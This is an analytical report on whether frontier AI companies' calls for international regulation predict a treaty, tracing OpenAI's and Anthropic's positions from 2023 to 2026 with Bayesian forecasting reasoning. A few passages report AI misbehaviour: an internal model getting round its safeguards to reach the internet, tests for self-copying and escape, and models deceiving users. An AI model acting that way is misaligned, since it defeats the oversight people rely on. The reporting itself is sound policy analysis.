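# Do AI companies' positions on international regulation predict a treaty?

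## What it means for a company's position to predict a treaty

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, the leaders of several of these companies have asked governments to regulate their work, and some have asked for international rules. Such rules would normally be based on a treaty, an international agreement that legally binds states. People who have to plan around AI policy want to know whether a treaty is coming, and the companies' positions are among the few early signs.

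Those signs appear to have a poor record. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most advanced AI projects would probably need "something like an IAEA", an international authority with powers of inspection. As of early December 2026, no such body exists. The appeals have now resumed. On 30 November Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and on the same day Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the US Congress for binding rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's previous essay on the subject as "no new laws, no real enforcement". A forecaster could decide that company statements don't help predict a treaty, or that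 the new round differs from the old one. Either way, she needs to explain what would make a company's position informative.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI took as its model, is an intergovernmental organisation with 182 member states, created in 1957 by a treaty that states wrote. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and tries to keep nuclear material out of weapons. Most of its inspection work is for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons declare what nuclear material they hold and inspectors visit the sites to check. Many of those sites belong to companies, but the companies are not members. The state accepts inspection and then uses its own law to make its operators comply. An AI company can call for a similar agency and volunteer for inspection, but only states can create the agency, so the company's position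 predicts a treaty only if it predicts what states will do.

### Which agreement?

A forecast must define which treaty it predicts, because a binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation of 46 states, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The Council's governing committee adopted the text on 17 May 2024, five days short of a year after OpenAI's appeal. A careless scorer could therefore count the convention as evidence that company support predicts treaties.

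The Council of Europe's AI convention should not count as a treaty that OpenAI's position predicted. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* describes years of negotiation among the member states, the European Union and 11 other countries, with industry present as an observer, so the work was under way before OpenAI wrote. The convention also has a different subject. It aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whereas OpenAI had in mind an authority to inspect the strongest systems.

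The convention also shows that a treaty can have several dates. A signature usually signals an intention, and a state becomes bound by a separate formal act, ratification. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 and lists Canada, Israel and Japan as having only signed. Someone who bets on "a treaty by 2028" should say whether adoption, signature or entry into force settles the bet.

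Most of what states have produced on AI falls short of a treaty. A political declaration records what governments intend but doesn't legally bind them. The United States and nine partners signed one on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026 (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Sometimes governments don't issue even a declaration. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

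A technical standard specifies how to build or test something, and it has legal force only when a law or contract refers to it. A voluntary pledge comes from the companies themselves, like the accord that the leading AI developers signed at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. Either may be a step towards a treaty or a substitute that reduces the pressure for one, which is a good reason to record them separately.

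The distinction between a treaty and a non-binding agreement matters most for the British proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. His government has asked for "international agreement" around four guardrails but has not called the compact a treaty. Companies could support the compact and G20 leaders could sign it on schedule without creating a binding agreement.

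### Leading indicators and lead time

A leading indicator is an observable change that tends to come before an event and raises a forecaster's estimate of how likely that event is. A company's position must pass three tests to qualify as one.

A company's position can predict a treaty only if the company takes it before states adopt the treaty's final text. The lead time is the interval between the company's change of position and that adoption. Long lead times help people plan, but they weaken the link between the position and the treaty, because almost any later treaty can then count as a success. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the world would "eventually" need an authority. No passage of time can refute that claim, so a forecaster has to supply the deadline.

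The position should also be rare when no treaty follows. Three and a half years have passed since OpenAI's appeal without a treaty, so it is a false alarm on a horizon of two or three years. If a company endorses international rules every year, whatever the prospects, another endorsement is no evidence that a treaty is coming. The useful evidence is a change in position, when a company stops resisting international rules or moves from general approval to supporting a specific text.

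Finally, the position has to add something to what governments' own conduct already shows. This is hard, because states make treaties and much of what they do beforehand is public. Altman and Amodei appealed for global cooperation at the United Nations on 23 September, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Forecasters already had plenty of evidence from governments by then, and two months later they had more. At a summit in Shenzhen, Trump declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents in September, but it was still not operational by mid-November.

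Companies know some things that governments' conduct doesn't reveal, especially what their unreleased models can do. The Axios article that Ya Libnan reprinted cites earlier reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If that is right, a change in a company's position might reflect private information about dangers that governments will face later. This is probably the best reason to pay attention to companies' positions.

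### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule puts these tests on a single scale. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the forecaster's odds on a treaty before the company's move, and the posterior odds are those she should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the move is if a treaty is coming than if it is not. If firms make such a move three times as often in the run-up to a treaty as at other times, the ratio is 3, and prior odds of 1 to 9 become posterior odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. If they make it equally often whether or not a treaty follows, the ratio is 1 and the forecaster should keep her prior odds. The ratio can also fall below 1, because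 companies may find a treaty easiest to praise when none is imminent.

Write T for a treaty by the chosen date, S for the company's shift, and G for everything that governments have visibly done. The ratio that matters is then:

P(S | T, G) / P(S | not T, G)

Because the ratio is conditioned on G, a company's position predicts a treaty only if it adds information beyond G. If a company merely follows governments, a forecaster who already knows G will find the shift in its position about equally probable with or without a treaty, so the ratio will be close to 1.

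Estimating this ratio from history takes more than collecting examples like DuPont, which switched to supporting limits on ozone-depleting chemicals the year before states adopted a treaty on them. That case bears only on the numerator, which is how often an industry supported international rules before a treaty. The denominator is how often an industry supported them when no treaty followed, and people seldom write books about those cases. Treaties that states concluded over an industry's objections also count because they lower the numerator.

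Treating each company's statement as separate evidence also risks counting the same evidence several times. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all spoke within hours of one another on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. If each statement has a likelihood ratio of 2, the three multiply to 8 only if each company's move is independent of the others, given the treaty's prospects. Because these firms watch each other closely and spoke on the same anniversary, their statements are closer to one observation than to three.

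### Why support and treaties might go together

Even a high ratio doesn't establish the cause. Company support may help bring treaties about, because negotiators need technical knowledge that the firms hold and governments find it easier to bind an industry that isn't fighting them. The British initiative somewhat fits this explanation. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on Saturday 28 November, and called for international agreement on the Monday. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, cites his conversations with the heads of AI companies as one source of his concern. But it also cites the government's own AI Security Institute and describes Burnham as pressing the two men on the risks, so either side could have influenced the other.

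Alternatively, firms may expect binding rules and adapt to them, either to shape the text or to prepare their products. The closest current example concerns national law. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely, and Anthropic's Amodei published his list of priorities for such legislation later that month. The timing only loosely fits adaptation, because Anthropic had argued for regulation long before the vote.

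A third factor, most obviously an accident, could also move companies and governments in the same direction. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Burnham's call came days after a cyberattack hobbled the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. If such events continue, companies may ask for limits and states may negotiate them without either having persuaded the other.

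A campaigner who wants a treaty needs company support to help cause one. If OpenAI's appeal is only a response to an accident, persuading Meta to make a similar appeal will bring a treaty no closer. A forecaster only needs company support and treaties to be correlated. For her, a firm quietly preparing for a treaty it expects may be stronger evidence than one trying to create a treaty, if the firm can see further ahead than she can. A company's reaction to a public accident is less useful to her because she will already have raised her estimate on reading the news. The reaction then adds only what the company knows about the accident and the public does not.

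Campaigning can also make a company's endorsement of a treaty less useful for forecasting. When activists, customers or its own staff press a company to endorse a treaty, it does so whether or not a treaty is likely, and the likelihood ratio moves closer to 1.

### What counts as a company's position

A company's position includes what it says, lobbies for, pays for and does, and these can conflict. So far this report has used "position" to mean roughly what a company says.

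Public statements are the easiest positions for a company to take. Lobbying, the effort to get officials and legislators to adopt or drop particular provisions, is more revealing because it deals with specific texts and often takes place out of sight. A firm can hedge by praising a rule in public while lobbying to delay it or make compliance cheaper. Lobbying can also pursue an aim that is hard to reconcile with the firm's public appeal. Alongside his call for limits, Amodei backed three bills that would tighten American export restrictions on technology such as AI chips. One of them would require closer tracking of chips sold abroad, which might someday help inspectors. But tighter restrictions might also make the excluded states less willing to sign any agreement.

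Companies donate to candidates and political committees, pay dues to trade associations, and fund research. This spending is worth examining separately from their public statements because a company can support a rule in its own name while paying an association that opposes it.

Conduct is usually the hardest layer to fake, since it can hurt the company whether or not anyone else follows. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it gives no figure. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is hard to judge from outside how much this hurt the company. The Business Times reported that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, but they were recovering from a fall the week before. Companies also don't always make such sacrifices freely. The blogger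 thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but adds that at other times circumstances compel it to act in ways that are not obvious.

The layers are most useful when compared. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, while Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait for itself. An insincere company might do this, but so might a sincere one that could not sustain the longer wait unless its rivals had to observe it too. The difference would show once a bill with the 60-day wait came close to passing, because the insincere company would then have a reason to lobby for a shorter one.

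## The 2023 calls for an international authority

AI companies made their 2023 calls for international control of AI in public, so the main evidence is what they asked for. The best-known call is the short post on superintelligence that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published on 22 May, six days after Altman raised the idea in the US Senate. Other companies asked mostly for national licences and safety tests. None of these proposals was close to a draft treaty, and they differed in what they left out.

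### OpenAI's proposal

The post is about superintelligence, which OpenAI defined as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* points out that the post does not define the term any further.

Their first request was for coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could together set up a project that existing efforts would join, or "we could collectively agree", with the backing of a new organisation, to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year. It isn't clear who "we" refers to, but if it means the companies, the agreement would bind no state.

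The proposal included no figure for the yearly limit and no way to measure what it would limit. Amodei's estimates to the Senate two months later show why setting and measuring such a limit is hard. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He thought the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Together, these rates imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. Even if governments had frozen the number and speed of chips, better algorithms would still have about doubled the total each year.

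OpenAI wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. Computing power is easier to check from outside, and OpenAI hoped that tracking it, along with energy use, "could go a long way". But capability is what makes a system dangerous, and the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls over time. On Amodei's figures, a developer could build the same system three years later with an eighth of the computing power, and so could fall below the threshold unless the authority had lowered it.

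Above the threshold, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model and how they secured it. The list ends in "etc." and doesn't include the power to stop a company from training a model, which a limit on yearly growth would presumably need. The authority would deal with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity as a whole, and leave countries to decide what an AI may say. This was a sensible concession, because the authority would not have to settle disputes like the one Senator Chris Coons raised at Altman's hearing, when he complained that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

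OpenAI also described a path to the authority, in which companies would first adopt some of the authority's likely requirements voluntarily and individual countries would then put them into law. OpenAI did not explain in the post what would move the world from one stage to the next. The first stage arrived within two months, when seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired both of that summer's hearings, welcomed them as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. The commitments turned out not to be a sign that the authority itself was near.

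OpenAI also wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects (those that publish their models for others to use and modify) from licences and audits if their models fell below the threshold. Quartz noted that it was unclear which models this would cover. OpenAI did say that the risks of "today's systems" seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the exemption appears to have covered everything it was selling at the time.

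### What Altman and Amodei told the Senate

Altman had more to say about national rules than about international ones. In the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator John Kennedy asks each witness what he or she would do if in charge. Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted safety tests before release, for example of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts to audit the results. Several senators liked the idea of an agency, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed the idea.

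Another witness before the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, brought up an international agency first. Altman then asked to add his support. He said that the United States should act first but that "we do need something global", and he offered the IAEA as a precedent. He admitted that this sounded naive but thought it was workable, because advanced models need scarce chips and the American government has power over the companies involved. He argued that the United States could therefore set standards that other countries would have to work with.

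Altman was describing something closer to one country setting the terms of access to a technology than to the IAEA model. When Graham said that a world organisation would never get this right without doing something about China, Altman answered that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some set of controls had global effect. In its post six days later, OpenAI again called for an international authority and did not mention China. It is hard to tell from these statements whether Altman wanted a treaty that month.

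Amodei's written testimony of 25 July proposed no international body. He wanted the United States to secure the supply chain for AI, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers, to keep the country's lead and prevent bad actors from getting the technology. He also wanted developers to have to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Third, he asked for money to improve the tests, because the science behind them was at an early stage.

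The supply controls were supposed to make the tests practical by giving America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". In effect this is an alternative to a treaty, since a country that is far enough ahead can slow its own developers without asking its rivals to do the same. In his written testimony, Amodei doesn't name China, but he warns that giving up the technology would hand its power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Companies pressed the same argument from competition in 2024 and 2025.

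The two academics who testified with Amodei were more interested in international arrangements. According to Hendrix's transcript of their opening statements, Stuart Russell of Berkeley supported an international coordinating body, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal asked for research in multilaterally overseen laboratories on countermeasures to rogue AI.

### The other statements and proposals

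On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. The statement includes no policy proposal, which probably made it easier to sign. Amodei mentioned his signature to the Senate, but added that it is hard to make policy about long-term risks and that it might be best "to approach them indirectly", by dealing with nearer ones.

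Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, proposed in its *Governing AI* blueprint of May 2023 that a government agency should license both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. In an interview with the Guardian that October, Hassabis suggested starting with an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. He said a counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory, could follow and do safety research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA.

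In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and co-authors from his company, OpenAI and several universities separated four jobs for international institutions: building scientific consensus, setting standards and monitoring compliance, spreading access to the technology, and carrying out safety research. The separation is useful because states could agree to a scientific panel long before they agreed to inspections. But a paper by employees doesn't commit their company, so this one shouldn't be counted as Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's position.

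### What a treaty proposal must specify

Negotiators need to know which states must join, what those states must do, how the others will check that they do it, what happens to a state that cheats, and when the obligations begin. The table compares the three most detailed company proposals on these points. Only OpenAI's post proposed an international authority, so the other two columns mostly describe American law.

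| | OpenAI's post | Altman in the Senate | Amodei's written testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | No states named | United States first, others later | United States only |
| Obligations | Safety standards, audits, limits on deployment, perhaps a limit on yearly growth | Licences and safety tests above a threshold | Safety tests during training and before release, secure storage of models |
| Verification | Inspections, tracking of computing power and energy | Independent audits | Tests and audits, with methods still immature |
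| Sanctions | None | Loss of licence | No release for models that fail |
| Timetable | "Eventually" | None | None, though he expected grave risks within two to three years |

The part of the post on verification comes closest to what a treaty needs, but it is in tension with OpenAI's argument that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. A worldwide limit would also have to detect secret projects. Tracking computing power would help, but it would help less each year if algorithms kept improving at the rate Amodei described.

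The lack of sanctions is a more serious gap. The threat of losing a licence can discipline a company, but no agency licenses states. The IAEA comparison doesn't fill the gap either. Quartz called that agency's record mixed, and recalled that North Korea had expelled its inspectors and left in 1994. An authority without China would have left out the country that most worried the senators, but OpenAI neither proposed starting without China nor explained how to bring it in.

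### Alarm or delay?

Some people at the time thought the companies made these appeals because they were frightened of what they were building. Others suspected the companies wanted to shape or delay the rules.

There is good evidence that the executives' alarm was real. At the May hearing, Blumenthal read out Altman's opinion that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman had published it in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, so he had no AI products to protect. Altman also agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a company like his out of business. Amodei volunteered that the standards he wanted might slow the whole industry.

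The strongest evidence for delay is that OpenAI wanted strict control of systems nobody had built and light treatment for those already on sale. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was not for "what these models are capable of today". He was also vague about liability, where new rules could have affected OpenAI immediately. He did not claim the legal immunity that protects social media platforms, but he told Durbin that he didn't yet know the right answer, while IBM's Montgomery supported a specific "reasonable care standard". While Altman was asking for an authority over future systems, OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels to soften the EU's AI Act.

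Some suspected that OpenAI wanted licences to shut out smaller competitors. The exemption counts against this, since most small developers would have fallen below the threshold. Companies also had a more ordinary commercial motive. Marcus told the Senate Judiciary Committee that global coordination would suit them because they would not want to train a separate, expensive model for each of 190 countries.

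Someone can believe that future AI systems will be dangerous and still prefer that regulation begin with those systems. For a forecaster, how much a proposal requires a company to give up matters more than why the company made it. OpenAI's 2023 proposal asked for no immediate sacrifice and set no date for a later one, so its likelihood ratio was probably close to 1, meaning it should barely change a treaty forecast. The same test applies to Altman's return to the IAEA comparison in 2026.

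### Bletchley Park

Governments first responded collectively on 1 and 2 November 2023, at a summit on AI safety that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also agreed to work together to understand the risks. The declaration was not legally binding and created no authority or inspections.

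On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies, without China, backed a voluntary plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The summit also commissioned a scientific report, chaired by Bengio. These steps were much closer to the first stage of Hassabis's sequence than to the inspections proposed in OpenAI's post. OpenAI had left open whether China would join the United States in a text on AI safety. China's endorsement of the declaration showed that it would, at least when the text imposed no obligations.

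## The turn to competition with China, 2024 and 2025

Less than nine months after China endorsed the Bletchley declaration, Altman proposed an American-led coalition to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Amodei proposed a similar coalition in October 2024, and by March 2025 OpenAI was warning the White House that American regulation could help China win. The companies moved away gradually from the kind of authority that OpenAI had wanted in 2023. Altman kept the IAEA comparison for a while but used it for a different purpose, and Anthropic continued to ask for domestic regulation.

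### Altman's coalition

The Washington Post published Altman's *Who will control the future of AI?* on 25 July 2024. He described a choice between a world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power, and wrote that there was "no third option". The day before, he had told Axios, in *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), that he didn't see Washington treating the matter as seriously as it warranted.

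Altman wanted better protection against the theft of AI models, many more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on exporting chips and investing abroad, and new ways for the world to agree on norms. Only the last concerned international bodies. He described his earlier proposal for something like the IAEA as "just one potential model" and offered two others. One would link the AI safety institutes that governments were setting up in countries such as Britain and Japan, and add a fund to help countries expand their computing capacity if they committed to "democratic AI protocols". The other was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that the US government created in 1998 to coordinate the internet's system of addresses.

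Neither would have the role of the authority OpenAI had proposed the year before. Altman's article proposes no capability threshold, inspections or limit on how fast AI improves. His fund would reward countries for joining, so it resembles the IAEA's promotion of nuclear technology more than its inspections. The coalition would not include China, though he said that setting norms would require an ongoing dialogue with it.

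Counting mentions of the IAEA could easily obscure the change. *The Future of AI* (Losey, 2024), a lawyer's sympathetic commentary on Altman's article, recommended international AI treaties and a neutral body to monitor safety, but Altman had asked for neither.

### Amodei's entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do, Amodei was more explicit about how a coalition would win. His "current guess" at the best approach was an "entente strategy". Democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting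 the same deal.

Amodei compared the offer of benefits to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology, which led to the IAEA. The comparison is imperfect, because Eisenhower wanted the Soviet Union to take part from the start, whereas in Amodei's plan the rival joins last, on terms the coalition has already set. That could still lead to a treaty, but only after the coalition had won the race, so the treaty couldn't be a way to avoid it.

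In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the whole approach fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The plan does depend on the coalition being able to control the AI it builds in a hurry, since building AI first won't protect the coalition if it can't control what it built.

### DeepSeek and the case for chip controls

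In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. It rivalled some of the best American systems and seemed to cost very little. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 17 per cent. Many people took the release as proof that American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China had failed.

Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that DeepSeek's costs were at best on trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 was built, was also somewhat worse than the leading American models, which he generously counted as another factor of two. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier. DeepSeek reported a cost of $6 million, while Anthropic had spent a few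 tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Amodei thought cheaper training would not make chips less important, because companies spend what they save on training better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips, but probably not a million. If the export controls held, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If the controls failed, both sides would have them, which he still considered dangerous because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses.

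This objection to a treaty with China goes deeper than the usual worry about cheating, because even a treaty that both sides obeyed could leave them equal. On Amodei's reasoning, equality would favour China unless the treaty also restricted military uses. He added in a footnote that he did not want to deny China the scientific and medical benefits of AI, only military dominance.

His figures also show that the American lead was small. He put DeepSeek's model close to American models that were seven to ten months older. A three-month safety delay would use up 30 to 43 per cent of a lead that size, so the "breathing room" in his 2023 testimony was already limited.

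### Paris and the White House request

Governments were also turning toward competition. The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was a successor to Bletchley, but DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) said attention there had moved from safety to competition and economic growth. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* described the summit as a sign that AI was becoming a source of geopolitical competition "instead of a reason for international cooperation".

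Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. In its statement, Anthropic first called for democracies to lead in AI, and asked for more attention to the supply chain, including chips. It also wanted international talks to deal more fully with security risks, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons or AI systems acting outside human control. At least 16 AI companies had already promised to follow their own safety plans. Anthropic wanted governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and to help measure the risks, with outside evaluators taking part.

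Anthropic was therefore still asking for binding rules on itself, but lighter ones than the compulsory safety tests Amodei had wanted in 2023. A transparency rule requires a company to disclose its safety plan, and perhaps to follow it, but doesn't necessarily stop it from releasing a model. In Paris, Anthropic treated the next summit as a place to put risks on the agenda, left enforcement to national governments, and didn't propose an international authority.

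The Trump administration had meanwhile asked the public what should go into an AI Action Plan, under an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In April the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 responses. The law and policy journal Just Security reported concern about China's progress in nearly every submission it compared.

OpenAI's submission of 13 March went furthest in using the rivalry with China to argue about domestic policy. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He listed the laws that American states were proposing as one of China's advantages, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government instead. Companies that joined would be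 protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, and in return the government could test their models and learn about the risks.

OpenAI wanted to divide the world into three tiers. Countries committed to democratic AI would have the freest access to American technology, countries with a record of letting chips leak to China would face stricter conditions, and China and its close partners would get no access. OpenAI also wanted American diplomats to coordinate global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure and encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies". Lehane proposed a "Compact for AI" among allies, mainly to ease access to capital and supply chains, with some common standards for protecting data centres. OpenAI no longer made the IAEA comparison or proposed an international body with power over the company.

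Google was less keen on restricting trade. GZERO Media's *Inside the fight to shape Trump’s AI policy* reported that the company asked for "balanced" export controls that would protect national security without seriously harming American companies. This suggests that a company can accept that China is dangerous and still worry about losing customers elsewhere.

In May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked what a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would do to America's chances of winning the race, and Altman answered that it would be disastrous. The question was leading, but his answer contrasted with his testimony two years earlier, when he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

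### The argument, premise by premise

The case against constraints has three premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will set the rules for it.
2. A Chinese lead would be dangerous.
3. Constraints on American developers would cost the United States its lead.

Constraints must therefore wait, or must bind China first. The companies agreed on much of this, but not on the third premise.

| | Altman, July 2024 | OpenAI, March 2025 | Amodei and Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2025 |
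|---|---|---|---|
| The leader sets the rules | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| A Chinese lead is dangerous | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, chiefly for military reasons |
| Constraints cost the lead | Not argued | Accepted for state laws and limits on training data | Not applied to transparency rules |
| Rules at home | Strong security against theft | Voluntary partnership, protection from state laws | Safety plans with legally enforced transparency |
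| Arrangements abroad | Coalition, with dialogue with China | Export tiers and a compact among allies | Coalition that isolates its rivals |

The first premise is plausible while other countries depend on the leader's chips or models. Altman's argument in his 2023 testimony relied on the same leverage. The premise gets weaker when a Chinese company gives away a model nearly as good as the best American ones, because other countries then no longer need the leader's permission.

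The second premise leaves open which danger is greater. Anthropic told the Paris summit that models can deceive their users if developers don't train them very carefully, so it was worried both about who would build advanced AI and about the AI itself. These worries conflict, because competition with China is a reason to speed up and the risk of losing control of AI is a reason to slow down. Amodei hoped that chip controls would ease this conflict by slowing China, so that the democracies wouldn't have to race quite as hard.

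Recent history gave little support to the third premise. By OpenAI's own account, the American lead shrank before March 2025, when no federal law limited the training of frontier models, so regulation can't have been the main reason. OpenAI could reply that it was worried about future regulation, and Lehane did count 781 state AI bills that year, but most bills never become law, and counting them doesn't show how much they would burden AI companies.

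Even if all three premises are true, they count only against rules that bind American companies alone. A treaty that slowed both countries equally would not change the lead. A company that believed the argument should have been interested in such a treaty, unless it also thought that China would refuse to sign, that inspectors couldn't catch cheating, or, like Amodei, that keeping a lead was better than a truce. OpenAI made none of these arguments in its submission. It complained that state laws gave China an unfair advantage and asked for relief from them, but did not suggest trying to bind China too.

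### Why the companies changed their argument

The turn began before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have caused it. Altman published his article six months before the release, and Amodei had warned the Senate about adversaries as early as July 2023. OpenAI still used DeepSeek as an example in its submission, though Lehane conceded that R1 was at best on a par with several American models. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told GZERO Media that invoking Chinese models was a "competitive play" by a company under pressure from cheaper, open rivals.

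A second Chinese shock in 2026 is also evidence against DeepSeek being the main cause. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), a Chinese model called Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley in July by approaching American performance at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many others responded by urging Washington not to restrict models that anyone can download. Yet two months later Altman and Amodei asked for global cooperation at the United Nations, so a strong Chinese competitor evidently doesn't prevent American companies from asking for limits.

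The change of administration also came after Altman's article, but it explains much of the tone of 2025. OpenAI opened its submission by quoting Trump's executive order on American dominance in AI. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* quotes Lehane praising the administration as "incredibly accessible". The White House had also asked specifically how to maintain American leadership, and a plan for an international inspectorate would not have answered that question. OpenAI's omissions from the submission are therefore weaker evidence of its views than the omissions from Altman's article, which he wrote on his own initiative.

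OpenAI's need for investment fits the dates better. In July 2024 Altman was already asking for government help to build data centres and power plants, and rivalry with China is a good argument for that help. By March 2025 OpenAI's requests included tax credits, loans, faster permits and guaranteed government purchases of computing power. But the need for money explains OpenAI's focus on infrastructure better than its opposition to state laws, since Anthropic also needed chips and electricity and still asked for enforceable rules.

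The firms had also become stronger. OpenAI claimed more than 400 million users by March 2025, and its executives were dealing with a government that wanted to remove obstacles for them. In 2023 the firms were new suppliers of an unfamiliar technology, facing senators who felt they had regulated social media too late. A company in that earlier position gains more by offering to accept oversight. The offer also carried less risk in 2023, because no particular rule was likely soon. By 2025 OpenAI had specific bills to oppose, and in its submission it singled out SB 1047, a California bill on frontier-model safety that the governor had vetoed the previous September.

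The new administration, the need for capital and the firms' stronger position probably account for most of OpenAI's change. They don't fully explain why Anthropic drew a different conclusion under much the same pressures. Its leaders may have been more worried about the technology. Its policy also served its own interests, since chip controls would have handicapped its Chinese competitors.

### What a forecaster would have concluded in mid-2025

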